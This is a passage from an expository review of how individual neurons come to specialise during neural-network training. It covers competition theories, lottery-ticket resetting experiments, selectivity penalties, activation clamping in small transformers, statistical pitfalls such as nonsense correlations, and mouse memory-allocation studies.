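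Pinson gives two reasons why nobody can fully predict the winning neurons from a single moment early in training. First, groups of neurons learn at different speeds, because ‖γ‖ depends on how many examples activate a group and how large those inputs are. At any given step, one group may have finished competing while another has barely started. Even in the first setting, the neurons supporting one class developed slightly later than those supporting the other. Second, the targets change during training. Once the error starts to fall, the offsets grow, neurons respond to different examples, and γ changes direction. A neuron that was badly aligned with the old target may be well aligned with the new one and catch up. Predicting from the starting weights alone is harder still, because the set of examples that activates a neuron can change in the first few steps.

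### Nine neurons out of 512

A different kind of theory leads to a similar conclusion. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 512 ReLU neurons on lists of 35 numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct output was the product of four of those numbers. Their training method added random noise at each step and used weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight. With enough training examples, nine neurons came to correlate strongly with the correct output, and only those nine had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the others.

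A mean-field theory simplifies a network by replacing the separate influences of the other neurons on one neuron with their average. The basic version correctly predicted that learning would begin abruptly once the training set was large enough, but it badly underestimated how much the networks then improved. Göring and colleagues hypothesise that the shortfall comes from a process they call input feature selection. In this process, all the neurons receive the same remaining error, but those that happen to start better aligned with the task get larger updates. As these neurons reduce the error, weight decay comes to dominate the rest.

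To capture it, they revised the theory to give each input its own typical weight size. If an input is useful, this size grows, which lowers the penalty on large weights for that input and lets them grow further. The revised theory closely matched the error of trained networks across different amounts of data and noise.

This success supports the feedback on inputs more than the race between neurons. In the revised theory, each neuron is still an independent draw from one shared distribution. The theory therefore reproduces the learning curves without any race between individual neurons, so the curves are weak evidence for one.

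The theory also can't show whether the nine neurons started with an advantage. Göring and colleagues point out that it describes the trained state and does not model training. Its distribution is the one that noisy training would eventually reach from any starting weights. Pinson's theory is about how the network gets from the start of training to the end.

### A fitness rule added by hand

In both of these accounts, the competition is supposed to arise from ordinary gradient updates. Shah and Khan (2026), in *Pruning as Evolution*, instead add a selection process to the network. They multiply each neuron's weights by a "population mass" p, which starts at 1, and update it alongside the weights:

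p_i ← p_i + η p_i (f_i − f̄)

f_i = |∂L/∂p_i| − c p_i

Here L is the network's error, η is a small step size, and c is a small constant that penalises large masses. The first term of the fitness f_i measures how sensitive the error is to the neuron's mass, and f̄ is the average fitness, weighted by mass. The researchers' update rule makes neurons with below-average fitness lose mass. An ordinary network has neither masses nor this rule, so the result cannot show that ordinary training selects neurons in the same way.

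Shah and Khan tested the method on handwritten digits, using a network with 768 hidden neurons and one random seed. They describe pruning as the extinction of neurons whose mass has fallen towards zero, but no mass fell below 0.6. Their settings seem to have made extinction impossible. The step size was 0.0005 and they limited the selection signal to 0.1, so a mass could shrink by at most 0.005 per cent per update. After about 9,400 updates, a neuron would still have at least 63 per cent of its starting mass.

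The researchers pruned the network after training by applying a cut-off. Removing the 35 per cent of neurons with the lowest masses reduced accuracy from 98.1 to 95.5 per cent, and removing half reduced it to about 88 per cent. The masses may still help identify which neurons can be removed with little loss of accuracy. Comparing these losses with those from removing the same number of neurons at random, or the same number with the smallest weights, would show how much the masses help.

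The paper defines two of the three update rules with the same formula, and they gave identical results. Shah and Khan nevertheless interpret the match as a sign that the simpler rule is already stable. The third rule adds a small "mutation" term and did slightly better at most of the higher pruning levels.

### Frequencies that survive

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a selection claim more directly by changing the starting property and training again. Their networks learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 59-hour clock, for example, 40 + 30 = 11. Each network represents a number as a list of 128 values, called its embedding, and passes the embeddings of the two numbers being added through two layers of 100 neurons.

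Trained networks tend to arrange the numbers in circles. In the circle of frequency k, the number n sits at the angle 2πkn/59, so consecutive numbers are k/59 of a turn apart. A random embedding contains a little of each of the 29 different frequencies, and Ding and colleagues call the strength of each one its signal. After training, the signals of all but three to five frequencies have usually fallen almost to zero.

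The researchers took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the data and the starting weights of the other layers. They calculated how often each frequency survived. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85.

Initial signal predicts survival in any one network less well than it predicts survival rate, because the rate is an average over 50 runs, which removes most of the luck. Suppose each frequency's chance of survival is exactly proportional to its signal and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 30 per cent. With enough runs, the correlation between signal and survival rate would approach 1, but the correlation between signal and survival in a single run would be only about 0.24.

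The controlled runs are stronger evidence. Ding and colleagues picked a frequency in a random embedding, raised or lowered its signal, and trained from there. The frequency survived nearly every time when they set its signal far above the others, and rarely when they set it far below. Because they chose the signal themselves, the result can't be due to some other advantage that happens to accompany a strong signal, so the initial signal does affect which frequencies survive.

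In another set of runs, the researchers built embeddings with two strong frequencies and all the others near zero. The strongest always survived, and the second survived more often the stronger it was at the start. But a frequency that started near zero sometimes grew strong, even when the second strongest did not survive. The account did not predict this, and the researchers do not explain it. Part of the reason may be that the networks need several circles. A trained network did badly when the researchers kept only one or two of its circles, but with three its error was close to zero. That could explain why a third frequency appears, but not why it sometimes replaces the second.

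Competition between frequencies also seems to depend on limited resources. Networks with larger embeddings kept more frequencies, and those trained without weight decay kept all of them but failed to generalise.

How fast a frequency's signal was changing at the fourth training step also predicted whether the frequency survived. A classifier that used this rate and the initial signal separated survivors from non-survivors with 83.8 per cent accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the cases were survivors. If four of 29 frequencies survive, always predicting non-survival is 86 per cent accurate.

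These results concern frequencies, and knowing that frequency 7 will survive does not reveal which hidden neurons will use it. Each frequency is a pattern across all the embeddings and can involve all 128 of their coordinates. Two later papers study the hidden neurons. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies, which compete until one dominates. If they start at equal strength, the dominant frequency is the one whose phases (its rotations in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights) are closest to matching. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the idea to other mathematical operations and proves that, if the phases already match, the component with the largest starting strength dominates.

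This explains a neuron's tuning by its own starting weights. It does not require competition between neurons, so a network in which every neuron developed a role could fit it equally well. Pinson's theory instead claims selection, in which some neurons grow while others in the same group lag behind.

### From a correlation to a selection claim

If an early measurement predicts a neuron's final role, a researcher without controlled runs like Ding and colleagues' has to rule out several other explanations.

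An early measurement may correlate with a neuron's final role because neurons had already begun to diverge when it was taken. Suppose a neuron's size changes at every step by a random amount that has nothing to do with any property of the neuron. Its size after a fraction f of training still has a correlation of √f with its final size, which is 0.32 after a tenth of training and 0.71 after half. This is because the final size includes the early changes. The alignment at step 500 in Pinson's networks and the rate of change at step 4 in Ding and colleagues' were both measured after training had begun. They may be useful for forecasting, but they can't show what first made the neurons differ.

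Another possibility is that a third property drives both the predictor and the outcome. Pinson's plot of size against alignment at step 500 may be an example. In the equations where neurons are free to turn, growth along γ increases both a neuron's size and its cosine. The part of its incoming weights at right angles to γ keeps a fixed length r, which is similar for all neurons when there are 1,024 inputs. Once v has become nearly equal to q, the product is

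a = r² cos(δ) / sin²(δ)

This is 0.9r² at a cosine of 0.6, 4.7r² at 0.9, and 50r² at 0.99. Every neuron here grows at the same rate, yet a plot of these values curves steeply upwards, much as it would if well-aligned neurons grew exponentially faster. The plot is therefore poor evidence that alignment speeds up growth. The cosines from before training are better evidence that starting alignment matters, but its effect could come from either a faster growth rate or a head start.

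Starting size is another candidate for a third property, as in Lampinen and colleagues' run with the easy and hard features.

Choosing survivors after training can produce misleading patterns. A researcher who takes the nine most important neurons in a trained network and looks back for something they had in common will usually find it. If the researcher tests 20 unrelated properties at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent. Studying only the survivors can also create false correlations. Suppose half of all neurons start large and half start well aligned, independently of each other, and a neuron survives if it has either advantage. Among the survivors, every small neuron is well aligned, but only half of the large ones are. Size and alignment would therefore appear negatively correlated, although they are unrelated in the full layer.

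Researchers can also overstate their evidence by counting neurons as independent samples. The 250 neurons in one of Pinson's networks share the same images, training order and falling error. If being in the same run gives a measurement a correlation of just 0.05 between any two neurons, its average over 250 neurons is about as precise as an average over 19 independent ones. Competition makes the dependence worse, because neurons gain at each other's expense.

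A difference between groups of neurons can also produce a correlation across the whole layer. If the neurons for one class happen to start better aligned and also learn from brighter images, alignment will correlate with final size across the layer even if it makes no difference within either group. Tsikouras and colleagues also pool neurons from 20 runs at each width. Pooling is less of a problem for their result because a theorem predicted each neuron's share in advance, but a separate correlation for each run would show how consistent the agreement is.

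### Unrelated curves that correlate

Some claims about training rest on a correlation between two curves, such as a neuron's selectivity and the network's accuracy across hundreds of copies saved during training. If selectivity rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent, both in a straight line, their correlation is exactly 1. Accuracy would have the same correlation with the number of hours the computer had been running, so the correlation by itself doesn't show that selectivity affects accuracy.

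Unrelated curves can correlate strongly even without a shared trend. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule found that unrelated series that change over time often have high correlations that pass the ordinary significance test. He called these "nonsense correlations". The standard example is two independent random walks. *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* (Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, 2017) simulated such walks with 10,000 steps and found that the middle 95 per cent of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. For 10,000 pairs of numbers, the ordinary test, which assumes the pairs are independent, treats any correlation beyond about ±0.02 as significant.

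Most of a random walk's variance lies in one slow swing, which also causes the smooth arcs in principal component plots. Two walks therefore tend to swing either the same way, which gives a large positive correlation, or opposite ways, which gives a large negative one.

Saving more copies of the network doesn't help. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner calculated that the correlation between two independent random walks has a variance of 0.240522 in the limit of very long walks, or a standard deviation of about 0.49. Using ranks instead of values doesn't solve the problem either, and *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) analyses that case.

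Correlations are more reliable for series that keep returning to a fixed level. Ernst, Rogers and Zhou (2025), in *Yule's "nonsense correlation"*, proved that for two independent series of this kind, the spread of the correlation shrinks towards zero as the series get longer. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) studies the same contrast for series measured at separate moments, such as weights taken from saved copies of a network. An ordinary correlation may therefore be reasonable late in training, if the weights hover around a stable point and the record is long enough. It is least reliable early on, when the weights are moving furthest and neurons are acquiring their roles.

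Smooth curves can also make a model of competition look better than it is. Ding and colleagues fitted equations in which each frequency's rate of change is a weighted sum of all the signals plus a constant. The fit was almost perfect, and the weights suggested that some pairs of frequencies compete while others cooperate. But with 29 frequencies the full equations have 870 adjustable numbers, and most of the signals decline smoothly together. A version with far fewer non-zero weights also fitted well, which makes overfitting less of a concern. Even so, a good fit doesn't show that a particular pair interacts, because when signals move together, different sets of weights can fit them about equally well.

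A simple way to avoid nonsense correlation between random walks is to correlate the changes from one saved copy to the next instead of the values themselves. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner note that the correlation between the steps of two independent walks tends to zero as the walks get longer. Using changes also removes the effect of straight-line trends, but not of every shared cause. Two neurons that learn during the same sudden fall in error will both change most at that moment, even if neither affects the other. Comparing one starting value with one final value for each neuron also avoids nonsense correlation, because it doesn't correlate anything over time.

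## Experiments that intervene during training

To test whether learning required a particular neuron, researchers have to intervene during training. Removing the neuron from a finished network cannot show this, because another might have taken on the same role if the first had been missing during training. Researchers have penalised or rewarded a property of the neurons, held activations at chosen values, changed the starting weights, and reset weights to their starting values before training again.

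### Penalising selectivity

In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos added the class selectivity index to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The average selectivity covers every convolutional layer but not the output layer, which has to be selective. The experiment used 20 networks for each value of α, trained on CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

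| Network and images | Average selectivity, no penalty | Average selectivity, with penalty | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | None detected |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None detected |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 |

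Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even when the reward was smallest, and a large reward cut ResNet18's accuracy from 52 to about 25 per cent. In ResNet20, the reward also left many neurons permanently inactive, which could have explained the drop in accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos therefore repeated the experiment with a "leaky" ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. No neurons became permanently inactive, but accuracy still fell sharply.

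The penalised networks have low selectivity and still work, so a network can classify these images without very selective neurons, whatever else the penalty changed. The evidence that selectivity itself is harmful is weaker, because the penalty may have improved ResNet18 through a side effect rather than by lowering selectivity.

### What else the penalty changed

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) found in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* that the penalty did help networks cope with corrupted photographs, raising ResNet18's accuracy on them from 13.5 to 17 per cent. However, the penalised networks coped worse with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image calculated to cause a mistake. Their early layers also needed more principal components to account for 95 per cent of the variance.

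Training networks for robustness also changed their selectivity. Training on adversarial images raised it, and a training method that improves performance on corrupted images lowered it. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity and robustness each affect the other. A third property that affects both, such as the number of dimensions a layer uses, could also explain the results.

A network can also lower a neuron's index without making the neuron less selective, by adding a constant to its activations. If we add 1 to every activation of the dog neuron from earlier, its averages change from 0.9 and 0.3 to 1.9 and 1.3, and its index falls from 0.5 to 0.19. The neuron still separates dogs from other pictures exactly as well as before, and the next layer can subtract the constant. Leavitt and Morcos also measured precision, which is the share of the images that activate a neuron most that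 belong to the most common class among them. Adding a constant doesn't change which images those are, so it can't change precision. Precision also fell under the penalty, so added constants can't fully explain the fall in the index.

Selectivity might also have moved from single neurons to combinations of them, as it would if training rotated the layer. In the first of two tests of this, Leavitt and Morcos compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations and other invertible linear changes of axes. If the penalty had only mixed the neurons, penalised networks would have been as similar to ordinary networks as to one another. They were less similar to ordinary networks, except under the weakest penalty in ResNet18. Mixing alone can't explain this difference, but the penalised networks could have mixed their neurons and changed in other ways too.

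In the other, more direct test, they searched each layer for the rotation that gave the highest average selectivity. The highest value they found fell as the penalty grew, so combinations of neurons had generally lost selectivity as well. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it stayed almost the same whatever the penalty. That makes sense, because the output layer has to recover the class from weighted sums of what these layers provide. Some selectivity in those layers probably did move from single neurons to combinations.

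### When selectivity matters

Leavitt and Morcos mostly kept the penalty constant throughout training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, varied the timing of the penalty in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Without a penalty, selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first epoch and fell over the next few, while selectivity in the last group of layers stayed high. They then applied a strong penalty (α = −20) to the early and middle layers only.

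| When the penalty applied | Accuracy compared with no penalty |
|---|---|
| From the start onwards | Much lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | About the same |
| First four epochs only | Lower at first, but recovered by epoch 20 |

The early and middle layers can therefore do without much selectivity later in training, even under a very strong penalty. Ranadive and colleagues call the early phase critical and describe the selective neurons in finished networks as a vestige of it. But the networks in the last row of the table missed the early rise in selectivity and caught up once the penalty ended, so selectivity doesn't have to appear by a fixed deadline. Networks may still need a selective phase at some point, because the neurons in these networks could have become selective as soon as the penalty ended.

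It's also possible that any strong disturbance in the first epoch would do similar damage. With α = −20, lowering average selectivity by 0.1 reduces the loss by 2. Guessing evenly among the 1,000 ImageNet classes gives a classification loss of about 6.9, so the penalty competes strongly with learning to classify. With α = −1 from the start, accuracy hardly changed. Rewarding selectivity during the first epoch also did harm, and both penalised and rewarded networks initially predicted a few classes too often. An equally strong penalty on some unrelated property of the neurons would show how much of the damage is specific to selectivity.

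Ranadive and colleagues also removed neurons at different epochs. In two of the three groups of early and middle layers, removing the most selective neurons did clearly more damage early in training than later. But at every epoch, removing random neurons did more damage than removing selective ones.

The extra objective in Srivastava and colleagues' 2025 experiment on neuron axes may likewise have changed more than its target.

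### Holding activations fixed during training

An added penalty affects a whole layer or network. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a more precise method called clamping. They held chosen activations at chosen values throughout training and let gradient descent adjust the rest of the network.

They studied small transformers with two layers of eight attention heads. Each input was a series such as A, 0, B, 1, A, where the letters stand for images and the numbers for labels. The network had to give the label that had followed A. Labels changed at random between series, so it couldn't memorise them. The solution has three parts:

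1. A head in layer 1 tags each label with the image before it, so that 0 carries the tag A and 1 carries the tag B.
2. A head in layer 2, known as an induction head, finds the label whose tag matches the final image.
3. The same head copies that label to the output.

During ordinary training, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent for a long time, while the network guessed between the two labels it had seen. Then the error dropped suddenly. Singh and colleagues explain the pattern with a toy model, which is easiest to follow with single numbers. Suppose the output is the product abc and should equal 1. With an error of ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at the rate

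da/dt = (1 − abc)bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, so a hardly changes. As b and c grow, a changes faster, and the error falls abruptly after a long plateau. If we clamp b and c at 1 from the start, the rate becomes 1 − a, which is 0.9 at first, and the error falls smoothly, without a plateau. A smooth error curve under clamping therefore suggests that the part still being learned has no interacting pieces of its own.

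Singh and colleagues applied this reasoning to one induction head. They fixed its attention on the correct label, which left only copying to be learned. The error fell smoothly, so copying seems to be a single piece. They then supplied perfect copying and left the network to learn tagging and matching. The error plateaued briefly and then dropped quickly, which suggested at least two interacting pieces. When they supplied both copying and the work of layer 1, the error curve was much smoother.

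These pieces also explained why some data delayed the sudden drop. More kinds of image slowed the learning of matching but not copying, and more labels slowed the learning of copying but not matching.

The researchers inserted perfect attention into saved copies of the model from an ordinary training run and measured the error that remained in each. The results were less clear, because copying develops alongside everything else in an ordinary run and so seemed to emerge suddenly in this test.

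Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a selection claim. Removing head 3, the strongest induction head, from the trained network lowered accuracy by only 1 percentage point, and removing any other head in layer 2 had almost no effect. For each of the eight heads in layer 2, Singh and colleagues then retrained the network from the same starting weights with the other seven switched off throughout. The network learned the task every time, though more slowly than with all eight heads, so learning did not require any particular one.

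Head 3 was also the fastest to learn alone, as expected if its starting weights gave it an advantage. But with eight heads, the fastest would also be the strongest by chance one time in eight. Head 1 was the second strongest in the full network but the third slowest alone, so its role depended on the other heads as well as on its own starting weights. The researchers suggest that head 3 may have helped it develop.

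One weakness of clamping is that a clamped part works perfectly from the first step, which never happens in ordinary training. The experiment shows how quickly a network can learn copying when matching is already perfect, but ordinary learning may go differently. Supplying the work of layer 1 also made the task somewhat easier, because layer 2 received the tags and labels separately instead of added together. The networks were tiny, and each standard run took about seven minutes on a laptop.

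The method also applies to neurons, but these findings don't. A researcher can hold a neuron at zero throughout training as easily as a head. Supplying a neuron's correct activation is harder, because usually nobody knows in advance what it should be. Using activations from a finished network only partly solves this problem. When Singh and colleagues fixed layer 1 to its finished state, layer 2 learned much faster if both layers came from the same random seed than if they came from different ones. Later layers have to read information from particular directions, which vary between runs.

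Researchers can also change which strategies work on the training data. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) trained small transformers to retrieve labels from earlier in a prompt, and looked for a gate that allows retrieval only when a label occurs more than once. The gate formed when retrieval was unreliable on prompts without a repeated label, but not when retrieval always gave the right answer. The data therefore determined whether the network developed a gate, but this doesn't explain why some units formed it and not others.

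### Changing the starting weights

The most direct test of a selection claim is to change the supposedly decisive property before training. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied the balance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. It defines specialisation as one neuron representing a feature while the others contribute nothing to it. This differs from class selectivity, since two neurons could contribute equally to a feature and both be highly selective.

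Their theory covers two neurons without a nonlinearity that learn the same target. As in the race account, u and v are the lengths of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, a = uv is its contribution to the output, and the imbalance b = v² − u² stays constant. Since (u² + v²)² = b² + 4a², and the theory assumes that the incoming weights already point in the right direction, each contribution grows at the rate

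da/dt = √(b² + 4a²) × (s − a₁ − a₂)

where s is the total the network has to learn, a₁ and a₂ are the two neurons' contributions, and time is in units set by the learning rate. Both neurons share the second factor, which is the remaining error. Solving the equations with s = 1 for two neurons that start with the same contribution gives:

| | Incoming length u | Outgoing length v | Starting contribution | Imbalance b | Final share of the work |
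|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 96% |
| Neuron B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 4% |

Neuron A initially grows about 50 times as fast as neuron B because its outgoing weight is large, so it removes most of the error before neuron B can grow. If both neurons had started like neuron B, the final split would have been even. Tsikouras and colleagues' formula for ReLU networks gives the same 96 to 4 split, because the starting value of G is 0.505 for neuron A and 0.1 for neuron B.

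Jarvis and colleagues then tested networks with nonlinearities. A "student" network with two hidden neurons learned to imitate a "teacher" with one. Earlier work had found that students specialise with sigmoidal activation functions, which level off at both ends, but not with ReLUs. By choosing the starting weights, Jarvis and colleagues produced ReLU students that specialised and sigmoidal students that did not. For both activation functions, the strongest influence was how unequal the two outgoing weights were at the start, though the overall size of the weights also mattered.

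The most extreme case is not very surprising. One outgoing weight starts at zero, so gradient descent initially does not change that neuron's incoming weights while the other neuron learns. The intermediate cases, where both neurons could have learned the task, are more informative.

Neuron specialisation also had practical effects. In one experiment, student networks were trained on a second task with a method that protects the weights most important to the first. Specialised students could learn the new task with their idle neurons and still perform the old one. When a student's neurons had shared the first task, the method either blocked new learning or let the student forget the first task.

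The evidence from more realistic data is limited. The researchers trained networks to compress and reconstruct pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, and multiplied the starting weights by a factor g in most of the encoder and by 1/g in its last layer. With a small g, individual units corresponded more closely to single properties of the pictures, and reconstruction was about as good. This fits the theory, but the experiment measured tuning, not which neuron comes to perform a given function. The main experiments used random inputs and simple targets, so they don't show how much imbalance matters in ordinary image or language networks.

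### Resetting and redrawing weights

In the best-known experiment on starting weights, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a network, removed its smallest weights, and reset the remaining ones to their values from before training. They usually repeated this for several rounds, then trained the smaller network alone. They called it a winning ticket if it matched the full network's accuracy without needing more training steps. As a control, they kept the same connections but gave them new random starting values.

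In a network for handwritten digits with 266,000 weights, tickets matched the full network's accuracy until about 3 per cent of the weights remained. The redrawn versions began to fall behind at 21 per cent, where tickets learned 2.5 times as fast and were half a percentage point more accurate. The winning weights moved further during training than other weights did, so they hadn't simply started near their final values.

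The result was weaker in larger networks. At the usual learning rate, tickets in VGG-19 and ResNet-18 did no better than versions with redrawn starting values. Frankle and Carbin found an advantage only after lowering the rate or raising it gradually at the start of training. They also confirmed another group's finding that VGG-19 can lose up to 80 per cent of its weights, start from redrawn values and still match the full network. They suggested that starting values matter only when a network has very few weights left.

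The redrawn control also keeps much of what training produced, because the list of surviving connections, called the mask, comes from a trained network. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) tested whether the mask carries information. Networks performed better when pruned weights were set to zero only if they had moved towards zero during training, and otherwise left at their starting values, than when an equal number of random pruned weights were set to zero. Setting to zero only the pruned weights that had moved away from zero was worse than the random choice. Pruning a weight that was already shrinking therefore has part of the effect of training.

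Later researchers used controls that remove different kinds of information:

| Control | Number of weights in each layer | Choice of connections | Starting values of those connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw the values | Same | Same | New |
| Shuffle the mask within each layer | Same | New | New |
| Shuffle the mask across the whole network | New | New | New |

*One ticket to win them all* (2019) found that winning tickets beat all three controls, and that shuffling the mask across the network hurt performance much more than the other changes. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) examined pruned networks that kept partly trained weights. These networks performed worse when the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, which shows that the trained values matter but isn't evidence about the starting ones. *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) attributed much of the disagreement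 to differences in how researchers trained their networks.

The disagreement has continued. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) found that tickets from a new search method beat versions with shuffled masks or redrawn values, especially when few weights remained. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) studied networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight. In two image networks, redrawing the values or shuffling the mask within layers gave about the same accuracy as the winning ticket, while shuffling across layers removed its advantage. The number of weights kept in each layer apparently mattered more there than which weights were kept or what their starting values were.

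Some small subnetworks learn better from their original starting values than from new ones, but this depends on the network, the training method and how many weights remain. The starting values therefore do not always explain a ticket's success.

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that ordinary training "seeks out and trains" a well-initialised subnetwork, but said they had not tested this. Resetting cannot test it, because the ticket trains alone and the conjecture is about which weights succeed when all of them train together. The conjecture also concerns weights rather than neurons, since pruning can remove some of a neuron's connections and leave others. Testing it would mean changing the starting values of chosen weights in the full network and checking whether those weights still survive pruning, much as Ding and colleagues changed the strength of chosen frequencies.

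## How to test a claimed selection mechanism

To test a claim about how neurons are selected for a memory, neuroscientists changed the supposedly decisive property in mice before the animals learned. The mice heard a tone that ended with a shock to the feet, and later froze when they heard the tone again. This memory depends on the lateral amygdala, a small region deep in the brain. About 70 per cent of the neurons there receive the relevant signals, but only about a quarter seem to change their connections during learning. The researchers wanted to know why only those neurons join the memory.

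### How neurons join a mouse's memory

In 2007 Han and colleagues injected a virus that raised the level of CREB, a protein that switches other genes on, in 10 to 20 per cent of these neurons. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2013) reviews the results. In normal mice, the neurons with extra CREB were about three times as likely as their neighbours to show signs of activity during training or recall. Neurons with a disabled form of CREB were about 12 times less likely.

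The virus determined which neurons had extra CREB, so CREB probably didn't just accompany some other advantage. The researchers identified active neurons by RNA from a gene called Arc. CREB might have switched Arc on directly, but raising CREB without training left Arc RNA at its usual level.

A neuron can be active during recall without the memory depending on it. In a later study, Han and colleagues tested this dependence by killing the high-CREB neurons after training, and the mice froze much less. Killing neurons that carried a virus without extra CREB had no such effect. But when the researchers killed the high-CREB neurons before training, the mice learned normally. The memory therefore depended on these neurons once they had helped store it, but other neurons could have stored it instead.

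CREB does many things in a cell, so these experiments left open which of its effects mattered. *CREB regulates excitability and the allocation of memory to subsets of neurons* (Zhou, Won and colleagues, 2009) reported that high-CREB neurons were easier to excite. A standard current made 62 per cent of them fire more than six times, compared with 19 per cent of control neurons. Silencing the high-CREB neurons during recall reduced freezing from 65 to 41 per cent of the time, but it made no difference when the researchers had also silenced them during training. The neurons therefore had to be active during training to join the memory.

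In *Neurons Are Recruited to a Memory Trace Based on Relative Neuronal Excitability*, Yiu, Mercaldo and colleagues (2014) raised neurons' excitability without using CREB. According to *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms for Trapping and Activating Emotional Memories*, the methods included a gene that weakens a potassium channel, an artificial receptor that responds to a drug, and pulses of light. The treated neurons again became part of the memory trace more often, and activating them was enough to make the mice freeze. The methods have little in common except that they raise excitability, so excitability is probably the property that matters.

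Cho, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran the whole sequence in *Excitability-Independent Memory Allocation for Repeated Event*. They excited a random set of neurons with blue light just before training, then silenced the same neurons with yellow light during recall. Silencing reduced freezing in these mice, but not in mice whose silenced neurons had received no blue light.

But the rule had limits. After a second training session 24 hours later, recall no longer depended on the original neurons, even when researchers excited them again just before that session.

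Evidence that excitability can determine which neurons join a memory doesn't show that natural differences in excitability do so. *Arc expression identifies the lateral amygdala fear memory trace* reports that naturally more excitable neurons also joined more often, which is some evidence that natural differences matter. The review *Engram neurons* reports that silencing the neurons that hold a memory disrupts its recall in many other parts of the brain.

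There is also some evidence of competition. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier findings that raising CREB changes which neurons join a memory, but not how many. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* reports that active cells in the dentate gyrus, another memory region, switch on inhibitory neurons that suppress neighbouring cells. Neurons in an ordinary artificial layer have no such inhibitory connections, so any competition between them has to work through the error they share.

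### Four accounts of why some neurons win

A similar experiment on a network would choose neurons arbitrarily, change one property before training, see which neurons take on roles, and check that the network depends on them. The design that follows is my own synthesis, and I know of no study that has run all of it. It tests Pinson's claim that the neurons whose incoming weights point closest to a useful direction win a race against the others. There are four accounts to compare:

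- Competition: well-aligned neurons grow first and reduce the error, which leaves the others little to learn from.
- Independent advantage: good alignment helps a neuron gain a role, but its success makes no difference to other neurons.
- Marker: alignment predicts success only because it accompanies the real cause, such as the norm (length) of a neuron's starting weights.
- Quota: the task determines how many neurons specialise, and chance events during training determine which ones.

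The accounts can each be partly right. In the theory of Tsikouras and colleagues, the target determines the total strength of each group of neurons, and the neurons' starting weights determine each neuron's share. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a neuron's norm grows faster when the neuron is better aligned, and the neuron aligns faster when its norm is larger. If neurons behave like this, alignment and norm will each matter more when the other is large, so an experiment should vary them separately and together.

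A strict quota already looks doubtful. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on modular addition with different learning rules. Two of the rules reached 99.8 per cent accuracy at a width of 2,048 neurons. When the researchers removed neurons until accuracy fell by two points, one network still needed 2.6 times as many neurons as the other. The number of neurons that carry a computation therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the task.

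Four interventions can separate the accounts:

| Intervention | Competition | Independent advantage | Marker (norm) | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange only the incoming directions of a likely winner and a likely loser | They swap roles | They swap roles | The likely winner still wins | Either may win |
| Raise alignment in random neurons without changing their norm | They gain roles and others lose them | They gain roles and others keep theirs | No change | No change |
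| Remove likely winners before the race | The best-aligned of the rest take over | The rest do not change, so fewer neurons specialise | The largest of the rest take over | Others take over, whatever their alignment |
| Hold the losers' error signal at its early level | The best-aligned losers specialise too | The losers do not change | The largest losers specialise too | More losers specialise, whatever their alignment |

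The marker column is based on the assumption that large neurons win by competing. If a large norm instead helps a neuron without affecting the others, the column's last two predictions are the same as those for independent advantage.

No single intervention is enough. Exchanging directions can't distinguish competition from independent advantage, because the two neurons should swap roles in either case. Removing likely winners can show that neurons compete, but if well-aligned neurons also tend to be large, it may not show what they compete on.

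### Why exchanging two whole neurons tests nothing

The obvious experiment is to exchange all the starting weights of a likely winner and a likely loser, then check whether their roles follow the weights. In a fully connected layer, they always will. The layer contributes

Σ_k v_k φ(w_k·x + b_k)

to the next layer, where w_k, b_k and v_k are neuron k's incoming weights, offset and outgoing weights. Exchanging all three between neurons 12 and 400 only changes the order in which we add two terms. The output stays the same, so the error does too, and each set of weights receives the same update as before. Training produces the same network with two neurons relabelled.

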